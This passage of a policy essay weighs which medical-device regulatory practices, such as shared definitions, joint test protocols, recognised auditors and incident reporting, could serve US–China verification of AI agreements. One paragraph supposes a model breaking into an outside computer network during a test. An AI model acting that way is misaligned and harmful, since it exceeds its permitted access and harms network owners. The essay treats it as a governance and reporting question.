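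Chips remain the biggest gap. Nearly every plan for verifying an agreement begins by establishing where the chips are, but the US and China kept their main dispute about chips off the agenda in September. It was still unresolved in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If China shared a full inventory of its chips, the US would also learn how well its export controls work.

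### Which device practices could carry over?

**Common terms** are the easiest to transfer. Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI or related subjects, and companies struggle to know which to follow. They want rules that deliberately overlap between countries, which they call regulatory interoperability. One lesson they draw from other industries is to agree early on definitions and measurements. Their aim is largely to help trade, so their work is more useful for companies that face many regulators than for states that distrust one another, but both need definitions. An agreement limiting "training runs" would have to specify whether retraining an existing model counts, much as device regulators had to decide when a retrained detector needs a new review.

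**Test protocols** could carry over in the form that seems workable for generative medical devices, where countries share a method but keep their own questions secret. For instance, China and the US could each test their own models for false content, using the same number of repeats and the same marking rules. They could do the same for dangerous abilities only if neither had to reveal its best techniques. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that would run only test code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's model or questions. Basic versions are nearly available, but today's chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state.

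**Recognised auditors** are a harder case. Governments could in theory jointly approve the organisations now working inside AI laboratories, as members of the single audit programme do with device auditors. These auditors could begin with a narrow question, such as whether a laboratory ran the safety tests it had promised. But China hasn't joined even the device programme, where the secrets concern things like complaint files. An American laboratory seems unlikely to admit an auditor approved by Beijing any time soon, or a Chinese laboratory one approved by Washington. More realistically, each country could start by recognising its own auditors, and the countries could then use a common report form and exchange summaries.

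**Incident exchange** has already begun on paper, and device practice could help here sooner than in other areas. All three device systems have rules on who must report, what counts as serious and how many days the company has. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements about the US–China channel don't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bucknall and colleagues recommend a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules on what information goes to whom.

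If a Chinese laboratory found that one of its models had broken into an outside computer network during a test, would it have to tell a ministry, and would the ministry have to warn the US government? A warning would help American companies protect their networks, but it would also reveal that China had a model capable of the attack. Reporting a death linked to a medical device reveals nothing comparable. The two governments could borrow the five-point scale that medical device auditors use to grade faults, and require a warning only for the highest grades.

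Other device practices would transfer badly to advanced AI. Substantial equivalence works because a new nodule detector resembles an old one, while each generation of advanced models can do things the last one couldn't. The FDA can have a faulty device recalled, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Access to American chips could give Chinese companies a reason to accept monitoring, much as access to the American market gave Infervision a reason to open its files to the FDA. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the US could verify how buyers use exported chips, it might replace some of its sweeping export bans with narrower rules. This would require monitoring technology that works, and China would have to accept American checks on its own soil. China might prefer to make its own chips, which would remove the incentive.

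Device regulators also worked slowly. The EU and the US took about two decades to complete the part of their inspection agreement that covers drug factories. Baker and colleagues expect that a severe scare could speed things up, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear arms control. A scare might create the political will within weeks, but governments would then rely on inspectors and informants for years while engineers built the hardware.
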